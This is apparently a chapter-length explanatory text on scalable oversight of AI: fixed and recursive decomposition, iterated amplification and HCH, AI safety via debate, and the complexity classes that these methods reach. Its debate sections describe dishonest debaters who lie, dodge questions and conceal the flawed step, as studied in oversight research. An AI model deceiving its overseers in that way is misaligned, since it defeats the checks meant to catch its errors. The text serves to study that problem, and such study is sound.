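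Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an extreme case of fixed decomposition. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that attempt the whole puzzle at once start to fail after five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues instead called a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

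The model made an error on roughly one move in 1,000. To correct these errors, the system kept sampling answers to each step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p on each vote, and if all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.999, the chance of getting every move right is effectively zero with k = 1, about 35 per cent with k = 2 and 99.9 per cent with k = 3. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs slightly more votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

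The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they were partly correlated. One step took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers counted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than expected by chance. Discarding these answers removed some of the shared errors, because the model tended to produce them when its reasoning went wrong. The filter would not have caught shared errors in short, well-formatted answers.

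The experiment is good evidence that errors need not accumulate, even over a million steps that must all be right. It did not test finding a decomposition, because the researchers deliberately supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step to separate carrying out a plan from devising it. The puzzle also suits small contexts perfectly, since the positions of the 20 disks capture everything that matters about earlier moves.

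In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*,

 the model chooses how to split the task. The system stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and its first few words. The model then writes code that cuts up the text, sends the pieces to further copies of a model, and stores their answers. The variable does the job of a pointer in Ought's scheme, because the model can pass on a text that it has never read in full. A system prompt tells the model to work this way, but the model decides where to cut and what to ask.

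Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, which passed most sub-questions to the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The four tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about code (CodeQA), answering questions whose answers are scattered across 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), counting and comparing entries in a long list (OOLONG), and finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition (OOLONG-Pairs). Scores are out of 100.

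| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no sub-questions | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the text in a variable and searching it with code. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit into its input. Extra levels helped most on OOLONG-Pairs, where the work grows with the square of the list's length, so 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs. However, that test had only 20 questions, and the scores measure only final answers, not how often sub-answers were wrong. Sub-questions can also lower scores, as when one level of them took another model, Qwen3-Coder, from 66 to 56 on CodeQA.

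These results give the finding hypothesis some support for questions where the material has obvious parts. A model can make a lot of progress on a question about a list or a code base by asking the same thing about every entry or file. A question such as whether users will dislike a change to the payment page has no such obvious parts.

Models can also get better at splitting questions with little training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a much larger model working recursively on other tasks. The small model's scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent. The training focused on the model at the top of the tree, which writes the code and sends out the sub-questions, because answering a sub-question takes much the same ability as answering any other question.

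## Amplification: training one model to stand in for the whole tree

A recursive system that splits questions while it runs has to make every call in the tree. If each call makes ten more, down to ten levels, one question takes about 11 billion calls. Amplification avoids running the tree by having a person split a question only once and a model answer the parts directly. The model can do this because it has already been trained to imitate people who had the same kind of help.

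*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks where nobody can demonstrate or recognise the right answer. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Data on how such choices turn out takes ten years to arrive, but a person could ask separately about each design's usefulness, costs and risks, and then weigh the answers. The weighing involves value judgments, which the model is supposed to learn along with the facts.

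### The training loop

Call the person H and the model X. The loop has four steps:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a sub-question. X answers it, H asks another, and so on for a fixed number of turns. H then answers Q, and the system records the whole exchange.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place on many more questions, with X still answering the sub-questions. The system keeps each question and its final answer and throws the rest away.
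4. X learns to give that final answer directly, without asking anything.

All four steps run at the same time. H′ is meant to save human time, since learning to split questions and combine answers should take much less data than learning to answer them. H′ needs new records of H's work throughout training because H responds differently as X's answers improve.

At first X answers at random, so H can give sensible answers only to questions H can handle alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. If X ever imitated perfectly, its answer to every question would equal the answer H gives with X's help, which is the equation that defines HCH.

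Christiano and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, which learned Go by self-play. AlphaZero searches ahead from a position, trains its network to predict the result of the search, and then searches better with the improved network. The rules of Go determine who has won, but amplification has no outside scorer, so if H splits questions or combines answers badly, X learns to do the same.

### Three rounds on a small tree

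Suppose a machine has five states and moves between them by the rule 1→3, 3→4, 4→2, 2→5, 5→1. We want its state eight steps after state 1. A person can look up a single step, and answers anything longer by asking two questions, each covering half the distance. The table shows the rounds as separate, although the real loop runs continuously.

| Round | Question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Answer |
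|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One step after 1? | None (looked up) | None | 3 |
| 1 | Two steps after 1? | One step after 1? 3 | One step after 3? 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Four steps after 1? | Two steps after 1? 4 | Two steps after 4? 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Eight steps after 1? | Four steps after 1? 5 | Four steps after 5? 2 | 2 |

The full tree for eight steps contains 15 people, eight of whom look something up. In round 3, one person makes two calls to the model from round 2, which stands in for everyone below. It can do this because it learned from a person who consulted the model from round 1, and so on. Each round therefore adds one level to the tree that the model imitates.

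If each round uses N training examples and each example needs q sub-answers, k rounds take about N × k × (q + 1) calls. With 100,000 examples per round and a tree of width and depth 10, that is 11 million calls in training. After that, each question takes one call, compared with about 11 billion for the full tree.

This estimate holds only if N does not grow too fast as the questions get harder and the model can produce the answer in one call. The model in the example can do this because the machine returns to the same state every five steps, so eight steps lead to the same state as three. If a tree has no such shortcut, training cannot fit its exponential work into one short computation.

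Christiano and colleagues expect the model to find shortcuts, and say it may solve a task quite differently from the way H split it. Shortcuts make the model fast, but it no longer writes out the small steps that an overseer could read, which were one of the attractions of factored cognition. A right answer is weak evidence that the steps behind it were sound. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) trained small models to judge positions in Go on a 4×4 board by writing out a proof. A model that wrote its whole proof in one sequence named the right winner in 96.9 per cent of positions, but only 81.6 per cent of its answers were both right and supported by a valid proof.

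### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing problems, using a short program in place of H. The last column shows how many times they called that program.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 steps of a fixed shuffle? | Ask about half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
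| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
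| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

X was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It read the whole problem, while the program saw only questions and answers. The program could also ask basic questions, such as where one step of the shuffle leads, and always received the correct answer. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64, increasing whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the answers in its own training data.

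The experiments compared amplification with a model trained on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and needed about twice as much computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of true answers, whereas amplification needed only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. If that ratio held for human experts, an otherwise impossible amount of labour would become feasible, though still expensive. But simple, consistent programs produced these splits, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real questions.

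The shortest-path program is more complicated than the table suggests. To find the first step from x to y, it queries X with that same question. It often also picks a random neighbour of x, queries X to find which of the two candidates is closer to y, and returns the closer one. Expanding this into a tree would never end, because the question is one of its own subquestions, but it works as a training procedure because each answer only has to improve a little on the model's previous one.

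### How the approximation can fail

Amplification saves the cost of the full tree, but not necessarily its errors. Suppose that an answer is right only if both sub-answers are right and the model then imitates the person correctly, and that each imitation fails independently 1 time in 1,000. If r_k is the chance of a right answer after k rounds, then

r_k = 0.999 × (r_(k−1))², which gives r_k = 0.999^(2^(k+1) − 1).

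The exponent is the number of people in the full tree. After three rounds the model is right 98.5 per cent of the time, and after ten rounds only 13 per cent.

Real training can do better than this, because a model doesn't have to copy random mistakes. If most of the answers to similar questions are right, it may learn the rule behind them and ignore the exceptions. In the shuffling task, X was always less accurate than the system it imitated, and accuracy fell with each extra level, but the losses stayed small. Christiano and colleagues also used an average of X over its last 1,000 updates, rather than its latest version, to generate the training answers, which seemed to make training more stable.

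A later experiment shows both outcomes. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own answers to slightly harder problems, without splitting the problems into subproblems. One model started with sums of up to 16 digits, written backwards, and in each round labelled 50,000 sums that were one digit longer. It reached 100 digits almost without error, without anyone correcting its answers. The same procedure collapsed on multiplication and maze-solving, because wrong answers from one round became training data for the next. Discarding answers of suspicious length and keeping those that won a majority vote fixed this. Neither filter requires knowing the right answer, but mistakes shared by the majority still get through.

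Errors also spread through systems that reason in steps at run time. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) reports that the error of small fine-tuned language models can grow faster than linearly with the number of steps. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder did worse on average with deeper recursion because it and its sub-calls often wrote code with syntax errors.

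Training can also fail because of the choice of questions, which have to include every kind of sub-question H might ask as well as the questions people care about. Christiano and colleagues could arrange this by hand for their toy tasks. In the shuffling task, they trained the model on both short and long sequences of steps, so it had already been trained on the kinds of sub-questions that a long sequence produces. Real work is harder to cover. A model trained to say whether a pull request could charge a customer twice may never have been trained on whether `is_paid` returns true for every paid order, even though H relies on that answer. Yang and colleagues' Go models give some idea of how much accuracy can suffer. Their recursive model reproduced the full search correctly for 91.8 per cent of positions like those in training, but for only 38.5 per cent when they trained it on short searches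 and tested it on longer ones.

The third weakness is that H may not think of good sub-questions. Irving and colleagues describe amplification as three trained parts, one that answers questions, one that asks sub-questions and one that combines the answers. The part that asks sub-questions learns from human examples, so it has no examples to learn from when no person can find the useful question. Debate gives this search to an opponent instead. Even capable models benefit from examples. Zhang and colleagues found that adding examples of good splits to the instructions greatly improved both the first split and the final score on OOLONG, their list-counting test.

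Christiano and colleagues reply that the splits don't have to be good. If ten copies of the model working together do only 10 per cent better than one copy, the model can still learn from their better answers, and later it can help choose the sub-questions. This is a much weaker requirement than a clean decomposition of every question, but working together has to help at every stage, or training stops improving the model. Without an outside measure of quality, it may also be hard to notice when this happens.

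### How depth and message size change the complexity class

Irving and colleagues describe PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, as recursion of polynomial depth. The five-state machine shows why, and the same method works for the earlier background service with 100 bits of state. To find its state after 2^100 steps, a person can ask for its state after 2^99 steps, then ask where it will be 2^99 steps after that. Each assistant can split its question in half the same way, and after 100 levels someone looks up a single step. Every message is short because it holds only one state and one number. It also works for any other computation with polynomial memory, since that much memory allows at most exponentially many states. Conversely, the clerk with the small notebook can work through any tree of polynomial depth in polynomial memory.

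Evan Hubinger extended this analysis in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He modelled the human as a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult the model, and put no limit on the model's power. He says a training method "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly, even if the human cannot check the answers.

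Hubinger first proved that HCH with plain text messages, which he calls weak HCH, accesses at least PSPACE. In his proof, each person carries out one step of a computation and passes the new state on in a question. The chain of people is as long as the computation, so it can be exponentially deep, far deeper than PSPACE requires. A reader pointed out in the comments that weak HCH could do more with such depth, and Hubinger proved this in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, published in July 2020.

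EXP, also called EXPTIME, is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger. A computation in EXP may fill an exponential amount of memory, which is too much to fit in a short message. So each question in Hubinger's second proof is about the symbol in a single memory cell j at a single step i. Both numbers can be enormous and still be short to write, since even 2^100 has only 31 digits. The answer depends on a few answers about step i − 1, and the chain ends at step 0, where the contents of memory are known. The published rule has a small error. For the cell the machine has just visited, it returns the old symbol instead of the one the machine wrote. The proof works once this is corrected.

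Hubinger proved only that weak HCH can do at least this much. Yang and colleagues proved a matching upper limit for recursive systems in general. There are only exponentially many short questions, so a computer could list and answer them all in exponential time. Pointers remove this limit because they let a short message refer to any amount of text. Hubinger's strong HCH uses them to store a computation's whole memory as linked lists, and each person changes one cell. This lets it solve any problem in R, the class of problems that some program always answers correctly in finite time.

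| Levels in the tree | Messages | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Short | P |
| Polynomial | Short | PSPACE |
| Unlimited, if every chain ends | Short | EXP |
| Unlimited, if every chain ends | With pointers | R |

The first row is P because a tree with a fixed number of levels takes only polynomial work in total when each person works in polynomial time. Yang and colleagues get PSPACE even at constant depth, but they limit how much text a call can hold, not how long it can run.

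For training, the second row matters most. Each round of amplification adds about one level to the tree, so a polynomial number of rounds gives polynomial depth. Hubinger's EXP strategy goes back one step of the computation per level, so a computation of 2^100 steps would need about 2^100 rounds.

Even the PSPACE result describes a model that nobody expects to build, because no polynomial-time program can solve every problem in PSPACE unless P equals PSPACE. One commenter on Hubinger's first post concluded that safety arguments about optimal models would not carry over to models people can train. Another agreed, but saw this as a reason to look for guarantees that hold for suboptimal models. Hubinger said the proofs were something like analogies, useful for seeing how powerful each proposal is in theory.

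## Debate: one line of argument as evidence for the whole tree

In debate, the search for useful sub-questions falls to a second model, which wins by finding the weak point in the first model's answer.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues describe the basic game in five steps:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each of them gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
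4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge's instructions can be as simple as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The same model can play both debaters during training, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. After training, users need only the answer from step 2, because the arguments served to teach the model which answers win.

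The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, a model that opens with a false answer will usually lose to a copy of itself, and training will push it towards true answers. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an informal test with people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. The debaters may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel and cannot fake it. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is defending "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the rectangle. Bob must now invent another detail to protect the first, and eventually he makes a false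 claim about a single pixel, which Alice can disprove by revealing it. Players who knew the game found it extremely hard to lie. A photograph is a favourable case, though, because every false detail borders on details that the honest player can see.

A recent test with written arguments found a smaller advantage for honesty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent.

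### Alaska, Bali and Go

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". A judge who heard only "Alaska" could not tell whether somewhere better exists. But if the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, these two answers are enough, because Bob will name a better place whenever there is one. Alice can therefore win only by opening with the best destination. If she wins, the judge also has evidence that none of the thousands of places nobody mentioned is better than Alaska, because Bob could have won by naming one that was.

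Comparing the answers may take a few more statements. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would have missed the passport problem by stopping after the second statement, and the faster service by stopping after the third. So the debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

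Neither debater mentions that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. People planning a holiday would discuss both points, but in the game a debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, Hawaii!", she would have admitted that Alaska was not the best answer.

Go has the same structure as debate. The best first move depends on an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies, so a novice cannot evaluate a move by looking at it. But the novice can watch two very strong players continue from that move to the end of the game and count the score. If the side that made the move wins, the move was probably good, because the opponent would have played a winning reply at any turn where there was one. A game between two beginners would be poor evidence about the first move.

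### The value of a small tree

Suppose Alice opens with argument A or B, Bob raises objection 1 or 2, and Alice gives one of two rebuttals. Each of the eight possible debates ends in a score from 0 to 10 that the judge can work out. Alice wants a high score, and Bob wants a low one.

| Opening | Objection | Scores Alice can choose from | Score she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3, 8 | 8 |
| A | 2 | 6, 2 | 6 |
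| B | 1 | 9, 7 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1, 4 | 4 |

We find the value of the tree by working back from the leaves. Alice moves last, so she takes the higher score in each row. Bob knows this, so he raises objection 2 in both cases, which holds her to 6 after A and to 4 after B. Alice therefore opens with A, and the value of the tree is 6. The judge sees only one debate, in which Alice opens with A, Bob raises objection 2, and Alice's reply leads to one of the eight leaves.

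The judge can infer the value of the whole eight-leaf tree from that leaf. The 9 under B would be better for Alice, but a competent opponent would never let her reach it, so the judge doesn't need to know it exists. If Bob mistakenly raises objection 1 against A, the debate ends at 8 and the judge overrates Alice's case.

Without an opponent, Alice would have to show a rebuttal to each objection to prove that she can get at least 6. That takes two leaves here, but it would take 10^5, or 100,000, in a debate of ten moves, five by each side, with ten options per move. Bob reduces these to one by choosing the objections he thinks are strongest.

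*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to trees whose leaves are true or false. When a claim needs only one of its sub-claims to be true (an OR), Alice picks the one she will defend. When it needs all of them (an AND), Bob picks the one he will attack. If the root claim is true, Alice can keep the debate on true claims, because a true OR has at least one true sub-claim and every sub-claim of a true AND is true. If the root claim is false, Bob can keep the debate on false claims, because a false AND has at least one false sub-claim and every sub-claim of a false OR is false. The judge checks the leaf they reach and gives the same verdict on the root.

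Some debates will run out of turns before they reach a leaf. Irving and colleagues would let a debater claim that the question cannot be settled in the time available, provided that the debater successfully defends this claim. In a game like Go, the debater could defend it by holding out until the turn limit against an opponent who is trying to win quickly. If judges accepted the claim too easily, however, debaters would learn to make it about every question.

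### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues also describe a protocol for counting prime numbers. There are 11 primes below 32: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31. Suppose Alice claims there are 12, and the judge has time to test only one number.

Alice must split the range into halves and state a count for each. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her previous claim. Bob then names a half whose count is false, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

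| Round | Alice's counts | Judge's sum | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15: 6; 16–31: 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 and 5 | 16–31 |
| 2 | 16–23: 3; 24–31: 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 and 2 | 24–31 |
| 3 | 24–27: 1; 28–31: 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 4 | 24–25: 0; 26–27: 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 and 0 | 26–27 |
| 5 | 26: 0; 27: 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 and 0 | 27 |

After five halvings, Alice has to maintain that 27 is prime. The judge divides 27 by 3, gets 9, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done five additions and one check without seeing the true counts.

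Alice could have moved the extra prime, for example by claiming 7 primes in the lower half, but she could not have removed it. If her total is false and her two counts add up to it, at least one of the counts is also false. The error therefore moves into a smaller range each round until the range contains a single number. Alice would have done best to open with the true total, 11, because she could then have given the true count for every half, and Bob would have had no false count to name.

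For numbers of up to n bits, the tree has 2^n leaves and the debate takes n rounds. At n = 100, the leaves are about 1.3 × 10^30 numbers, roughly 2 × 10^28 of them prime. The judge does 100 additions of numbers with at most 31 digits and then one primality test, which a computer can do quickly. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^15 here.

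Alice loses this debate even if her total is off by one. Random checks could not replace Bob. If Alice labelled every number "prime" or "not prime" and got one wrong, a judge who tested a thousand at random would have less than a 1 in 10^27 chance of finding the mistake. The same halving works for checking a very long computation, and a general theorem extends debate to every problem in PSPACE.

### Alice commits before Bob chooses

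Bob can catch the false total only because Alice must state the counts for both halves before she knows which one he will attack. If she had to count only the half he asks about, she could claim 12 primes in total, then truthfully say 5 for the upper half or 6 for the lower half. Either answer would pass any check, and the judge would never learn that the two counts add up to 11. Similarly, when Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, liars won more often if they did not have to name their digit in advance.

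It is harder to hold debaters to their commitments in ordinary language. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates between people at OpenAI in late 2019, gives an example in which the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The debater splits the range at 5 and says that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, this is true, but the ranges overlap and the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges do not overlap, but the second contains only one prime, 7. The debater wants to use whichever meaning suits the objection. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the opponent ask a copy of the debater which meaning is intended, without the copy knowing which claim is under attack. They call this procedure cross-examination.

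Committing to broad claims also keeps debates short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simple model in which debaters can only reveal individual facts, and found that these debates may need as many rounds as there are relevant facts. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 1,000 switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. After seeing 999 of them, the judge can still only guess. If Alice instead has to say whether the number is odd or even in each half, and the debate continues in the same way within one of the halves, ten rounds are enough to reach a single switch.

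### One located flaw loses the debate

Alice was wrong about only one number out of 32, so a judge who scored overall accuracy would have rated her highly. In a tree with 2^100 leaves, a lie that changes the final answer can be a far smaller part of the argument. The judge therefore has to rule against Alice as soon as Bob shows that one of her claims is false, even if the rest of her case looks good.

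Competitive debating has nearly the opposite convention, since speakers lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. If Bob had to answer everything, the debate would cover the whole tree again. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find it unnatural to rule against a debater over a single misleading point. When Bob makes one stirring point and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may still believe the stirring one.

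Dishonest debaters also try to keep the judge from examining the flaw in their argument. Barnes and colleagues' early debates had few rules, and dishonest debaters ignored questions about the weak step, or pretended not to understand them, and repeated the most persuasive part of their case. The researchers responded with a format in which each round deals with one disputed claim from the previous round, and the last round decides the winner.

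The rule works poorly for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, because some of the pieces can be wrong without weakening the conclusion much. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. People are often bad at judging probabilistic arguments, so this proposal needs testing.

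### Bob can tell which half is false

Bob's choices look easy in the table because the true counts appear next to Alice's. For the first choice, he had to know that there are five primes from 16 to 31, which is the original problem at half the size. With 100-bit numbers, he would need exact counts over ranges of 2^99 numbers. Irving and colleagues can assume he is able to get them because the debaters in their theory have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) object that the original framework relies on an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of steps.

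Bob gains little from knowing only that the total is wrong. If exactly one of Alice's two counts is false in every round and Bob guesses which, he reaches the false leaf with probability 1/2^n, which is 1 in 32 for the small example and about 1 in 10^30 for 100-bit numbers. Even if he picks the right half nine times out of ten, he follows the error through 100 rounds only about once in 38,000 debates. A single wrong choice loses him the debate, because Alice can tell the truth from then on.

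Debaters of equal strength avoid part of this problem. A much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, so Irving and colleagues want the two to be equally strong, which is easy when one model plays both sides. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes. This would make an intentional lie easy to discover but not necessarily easy to refute, because Bob might learn that Alice does not believe her total and still not know which half to attack. Alice might not know either. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that people could build arguments with a flaw that neither side could locate. Most of the later problems with debate involve the assumption that Bob can find the false half.

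### Debate compared with amplification

Amplification can also count primes by splitting the range in half. A person who wants the number of primes below 32 asks the model to count the primes in each half, then adds the answers. The person has to think of the split, and the model has to get both halves right. In debate, the rules or Alice supply the split, and the judge follows only the half that Bob disputes.

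Irving and colleagues match the three trained parts of amplification to the parties in a debate. Alice corresponds to the part that answers questions, the judge to the part that combines the answers, and Bob to the part that asks sub-questions. Because Bob learns by winning, he can find a challenge that no person would have thought of, as long as the judge can recognize its force once he makes it.

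Bob's search also makes debate much shallower when there are many options. Suppose a person can compare two holiday destinations at a time and has 1,024 to choose from. In amplification, the person asks for the best destination in each half of the list and compares the two, which takes a tree of ten levels and 1,023 comparisons. A million destinations would take 20 levels. Debate needs two moves in either case, one destination from Alice and a better one from Bob if he can find it. This requires the judge's preferences to be consistent. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, Bob can beat whichever of the three Alice names, so his win doesn't show which is best.

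Amplification gets the same advantage if its designers train the part that asks sub-questions to expose inconsistencies in the model's answers rather than to imitate people. Debaters can also learn from statements people have written. The two methods differ more in their training signals. Amplification provides a target for every answer, while debate provides one verdict for the whole exchange, which doesn't directly tell a losing debater which statement was the mistake. Debate also has to keep Bob good at catching lies after Alice stops telling them. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

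## Why a polynomial-time judge can settle every PSPACE problem

In the debate about counting primes, a judge that can do only a small amount of work settles a question about an exponentially large tree. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a debate that lets a limited judge do the same. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory.

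The theorem concerns a simplified game. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. They take turns writing messages, and both the number of messages and the length of each stay below a fixed power of n, the length of q. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads q and all the messages, then outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins.

Both debaters see every message and there are no draws, so for each question exactly one of them has a winning strategy, a way to win against every possible reply. We can find which one by working back from the last message, as with the small tree of scores.

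The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE can be settled by a debate with a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial number of moves, in which Alice has a winning strategy whenever the right answer is yes and Bob has one whenever it is no. If both play optimally, the verdict is always right. Although Alice is assigned the yes side, she can still argue that the answer to a question q is no by defending the claim "the answer to q is no". Deciding whether that claim is true is also a PSPACE problem, because an algorithm can flip its final answer without using more memory.

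### What each extra move adds

With no moves, the judge has to compute the answer alone, so it can solve exactly the problems in P. With one move by Alice, the answer is yes if some message x gives H(q, x) = 1. This is the definition of NP, with x as the witness.

When only Bob moves, the answer is yes if no message he could send makes the judge reject. The questions that can be settled this way form the class coNP. One example is the reviewer's question about the pull request, whether *no* input crashes the new code within a fixed number of steps. If some input does, Bob can supply it and the judge can run the code on it.

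Some questions need both debaters. Suppose Alice claims there is a shorter version of a function that gives the same output on all 2^100 possible inputs. She can write down the shorter version, but the judge cannot test it on every input. Bob therefore tries to name an input on which the two versions differ, and the judge runs both versions on that input. If the two versions are equivalent, no such input exists.

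The theory of such games began with a similar question. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) recounts that in 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer were trying to classify the problem of whether a logical formula has no shorter equivalent. Neither this problem nor its opposite seemed to be in NP, so they defined a series of larger classes, now called the polynomial hierarchy. Each level allows one more move. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and marks a move by Alice, and ∀ means "for all" and marks a move by Bob. The last column gives the training method that Irving and colleagues match to each class.

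| Moves | The answer is yes if | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ2P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number k | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … : H(q, x₁, …, x_k) = 1 | ΣkP | k-round games |
| Polynomial in n | The same, with more moves for longer questions | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

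Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ. If P equaled NP, every fixed level of the hierarchy would also equal P, because the judge could work out alone whether the last speaker has a winning message. The debate could then drop its last move, then the one before it, and so on. Each dropped move may raise the judge's running time to a higher power, for example from n² to n⁶ to n¹⁸. The running time stays polynomial if the number of moves is fixed, but it may not if that number grows with n. So a proof that P = NP would not automatically show that P = PSPACE.

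It also matters whether the number of moves can grow with the length of the question. Fortnow notes that if the polynomial hierarchy equalled PSPACE, a single level of it would contain all of PSPACE. Some fixed number of moves, perhaps seven, would then be enough for every PSPACE problem at every length, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Playing out a formula

The standard PSPACE problem is to decide whether a quantified formula is true. The variables in such a formula can be true or false, and each comes with "there is" or "for all". For example:

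There is x, for all y, there is z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

To debate this formula, Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, and then Alice chooses z. The judge substitutes the three values into the formula and checks its three clauses. Alice wins if every clause is true.

| Alice's x | Bob's y | What Alice needs for z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False, because of the third clause | Alice |
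| True | False | True, because of the second clause | Alice |
| False | True | False, because of the third clause | Alice |
| False | False | Nothing works, because the first clause is already false | Bob |

Alice wins by setting x to true and then setting z to the opposite of Bob's y. If she sets x to false, Bob can set y to false, and she loses whichever value she picks for z. The formula is true because she has a winning strategy, even though she can lose by playing badly.

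Changing the order of the moves can change the answer. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, he could copy her choice and make a clause false. The third clause is false when y and z are both true, and the second is false when both are false. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz prove a general version of this in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*. If Alice sees none of Bob's messages, she may as well write all of hers first. A debate before a polynomial-time judge can then settle only problems in Σ2P, the class for two moves, however many messages they write.

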